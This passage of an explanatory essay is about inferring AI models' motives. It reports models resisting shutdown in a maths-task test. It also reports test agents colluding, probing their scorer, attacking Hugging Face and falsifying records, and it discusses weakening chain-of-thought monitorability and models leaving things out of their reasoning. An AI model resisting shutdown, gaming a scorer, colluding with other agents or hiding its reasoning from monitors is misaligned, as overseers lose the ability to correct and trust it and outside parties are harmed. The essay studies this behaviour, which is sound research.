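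This is better evidence than behaviour alone, because it can distinguish a model that isn't heading for the goal from one that represents the goal's location incorrectly. But a probe can find information that the model never uses. To rule that out, researchers have to alter the representation and see whether the behaviour changes. According to Arghal and colleagues, earlier researchers found a representation of the board that had a causal role in a network trained to predict Othello moves.

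*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* measured how fully models use their abilities. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could measure each one any number of times, but every measurement had a random error of about 10%. The researchers first tested how accurately the model could measure a block when that was its only task. From this they calculated how tall its towers would be if it measured as accurately in the larger task.

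With five blocks, two chosen at random have an average total height of 15 cm, and the two tallest average 17.5 cm. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 17 cm, but its towers average only 16.5 cm. Its score is then

(16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75.

The researchers tested the models in March and April 2025. Most scored below the maximum of 1, often because they took too few measurements. Urging them to try harder helped only a little. Those models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the method still applies.

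However, a score below 1 may mean that the model pursues the tower only weakly, or that it also has a competing aim, such as saving effort. *Model Incrimination*, a paper on how to find the motives behind worrying behaviour, concluded that the model Kimi K2 Thinking takes short cuts because it tends to prefer whatever needs less effort. The tower score also covers only an assigned goal, so it can't reveal a goal that nobody gave the model, which is what people suspected in the shutdown case.

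### Whether the models wanted to survive

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* investigates why models resisted shutdown. The researchers rebuilt Palisade's test and varied it. The model had to request maths problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. The third problem came with a message that the next request would shut the machine down. To comply with the shutdown, the model therefore had to make that request and leave the task unfinished.

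| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown beforehand | 7% |
| To allow a shutdown if one came | 84% |
| That allowing it mattered more than any other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and that it would be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| To shut down only once the task was finished | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. The researchers counted anything except an immediate request as a failure to comply, so the low figure in the first row doesn't mean that the model sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. It often tried to hand in its answers early or save its work. When it didn't comply despite the warning, its written reasoning included statements that it had to find a way to finish the task or avoid losing its progress. In 89% of those cases, the reasoning also included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the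 puzzle.

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, in 500 runs each, both under the clearer instructions and when the shutdown came after the task. In a follow-up published at about the same time, Palisade found that clearer instructions reduced resistance without eliminating it. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording and confirmed that it worked less well than Google DeepMind's wording.

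A model that did prevent the shutdown avoided it in the ordinary sense. The shutdown would otherwise have happened, and the model acted because of the warning. But this doesn't show that the model valued survival. A hare running for cover avoids the trees in its way only because hitting one would stop it from reaching cover. Similarly, a model may avoid a shutdown only because being shut down would leave the maths unfinished.

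The last row of the table tests this most directly. Once the task is done, a model that resists only to finish it has no reason to resist, but a model that wants to survive still does. The rows with clearer instructions are less informative because a model might want to survive but want even more to obey. That could also be true in the last row, where the model was still being told to shut down. A better test would threaten a model with shutdown after it had finished its work, without telling it to cooperate. Even if a model complies in all 1,000 runs, its true rate of resistance could still be as high as about 0.3%.

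The discussion under Google DeepMind's post was mostly about how much this matters. One commenter argued that a capable system will find reasons to resist shutdown whatever its goal is, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system keeps running. On this view, the worry never depended on an innate drive to survive. The commenter added that if an explicit instruction stops the system from resisting, that shows only that it currently gives more weight to the instruction than to this reasoning, and nobody can write an instruction against every harmful means a system might use.

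The reply was that the source of the goal matters a great deal. If a model resists only because of its current task, its users can tell it that certain limits take precedence over the task, but they can't rely on that instruction if the model has a goal of its own that persists across tasks. The commenter answered that a system that concluded anew in every task that it should keep itself running would be about as dangerous as one that always had that goal.

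Both sides can accept the experimental results, which count against a strong drive to survive in these models but also show them treating shutdown as an obstacle to a task. How dangerous that is depends on whether instructions will keep overriding such reasoning in more capable systems, which a test of models from 2025 can't settle.

### The attack on Hugging Face

A motive is harder to establish when investigators can't rerun the events. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on automatically scored cybersecurity tasks. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to work out why in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI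 gave it about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and written.

METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, although the obvious guess is that they wanted to steal the answers. Many of them had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test. They soon worked out which answers the scorer would accept, but they believed it would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so submitting the answers would have worked.

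The intentional stance is useful here because the agents' actual situation doesn't explain what they did. Their behaviour makes sense only if they had a false belief about the scorer, just as the hare's dash towards the hedge makes sense only if it doesn't know about the second fox. Some agents warned newcomers not to look at the answers, in case the scorer disqualified them. They were trying to avoid disqualification, but they didn't actually avoid anything, because there was no threat of it.

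Attributing to each agent the goal of passing its own task doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but would give the others useful information. Agents recruiting volunteers looked for those with little of their budget left, who had less to lose. According to METR, agents joined the attack because they thought the research would be widely useful and were generally inclined to help their peers, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their assignment. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for some hours before the attack joined in. The LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* mentions one that refused because it judged the attack malicious.

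METR had far more material than Google DeepMind but less control over it. It couldn't run the main model involved, so it couldn't test whether new agents would still target Hugging Face if told that the scorer made no further checks. Activity did fall when the attack revealed nothing useful about the scorer, as METR's explanation predicts, but many agents also stopped running at about that time. The team had to rely on AI systems to read most of the records. About 7% of the records contained commands or results that the agents had falsified, though every case the team found was a small trial. METR's account of the motive is the best available explanation of a large body of evidence, but nobody has tested it by changing the conditions.

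### What models write about their reasons

Much of METR's evidence came from the agents' written reasoning, the text a model produces while working towards an answer or an action. This text can be a misleading record of the model's motives even when the model isn't trying to hide anything.

Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that?*, asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email seeking money from investors. Among the company's files was a legal review revealing that its main client used its product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, the model raised the problem in the email. The researchers then changed one thing at a time:

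| Change | Runs in which the model raised the problem |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Legal review contains nothing worrying | 0% |
| Ethical content removed | 35% |
| Several motives removed together | about 3% |

Ethical concerns therefore had the largest effect of any single motive, but they weren't the reason the model gave most often for its actions, and it usually gave several reasons at once. The model raised the problem in 88% of runs when writing to the company's board, but in only 29% when writing to a reporter and 23% when writing to a regulator. This suggests that its decision also depended on whether the reader stood to lose money.

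Removing one motive at a time can hide the influence of another. Moving the surveillance from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference at first, but it lowered the rate from 18% to 13% once the researchers removed several stronger motives. The farmer who was ready to shoot the fox hid the effect of the hare's swerve in the same way. Aditya and Gerson also warn that changing the instructions may alter more than the experimenter intended. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* adds that investigators using a test with conflicting instructions may discover the conflict rather than the motive. This is roughly what happened with the shutdown test.

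A comment on *Why did my model do that?* draws a more radical conclusion from another of its experiments, suggesting that there may be no fixed fact about Kimi K2 Thinking's motive. The model had read a file containing a secret number. When researchers asked it in the same conversation whether this had been legitimate, it said yes 80% of the time. When they showed it the whole episode as someone else's, it never said yes. But the researchers asked whether the act was acceptable, not why the model did it. People also judge their own conduct more kindly than other people's, and we don't conclude that they had no motives. To find out why the model opened the file, researchers would have to vary what it could gain by doing so.

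Researchers have also tested whether written reasoning mentions what influenced an answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that gave models questions with hints. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Later work found that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned, so an omission doesn't always make the reasoning false.

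Newer models may reveal less of their reasoning. In December 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that some are weakening faster than they expected. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working, while earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified things out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI had no figures on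 how often they leave things out in ordinary use.

Reading a model's reasoning as well as its actions can even make a reader less accurate. In a British test that Exame describes, one OpenAI model looked for violations in the records of another. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI didn't explain why, but a plausible justification may have made a bad action look acceptable. Other experiments have found that reading the reasoning exposes problems the actions alone don't reveal. *Model Incrimination* recommends the most sensible approach, which is to read the reasoning for ideas about the motive and then test those ideas by changing the situation.

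### Goals, consciousness and responsibility

None of this evidence shows whether a model is conscious. When clearer instructions raise compliance from 84% to 100%, we learn something only about what the model was trying to do. Dennett can separate the question of goals from the question of consciousness, since he thought a chess computer could want to win in the relevant sense without being conscious. This is harder for Steward, who requires an agent to have a point of view, so she might doubt that a language model is an agent even if its hardware were indeterministic.

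Having a goal isn't enough to make something responsible for what it does. The hare has a goal and is very probably conscious, but nobody blames it for anything. *Unsettled Law* (2024), which discusses how existing law applies to AI, says that generative models have no intent because they merely make statistical associations between pieces of text. As an argument against goals, this repeats Malcolm's mistake. Even if all of a model's calculations are statistical, it can still be true that the model would have accepted the shutdown if it hadn't been trying to finish the task. *Unsettled Law* itself concedes that when a model works out how to do a task, compares the likely results and carries out a plan, this begins to look very much like intent.

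Criminal law considers more than whether there was a goal, though. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) points out that the law distinguishes acting on purpose from acting knowingly, recklessly or negligently, and that nobody has settled how to apply these categories to a model. The paper also raises the question of whose state of mind should count when a person hands a controversial decision to an AI. Attributing a goal to the AI doesn't excuse that person. Someone who sets a dangerous dog loose in a playground may be reckless even though the dog has aims of its own, and so may someone who gives an AI agent a task and access to other people's computers.
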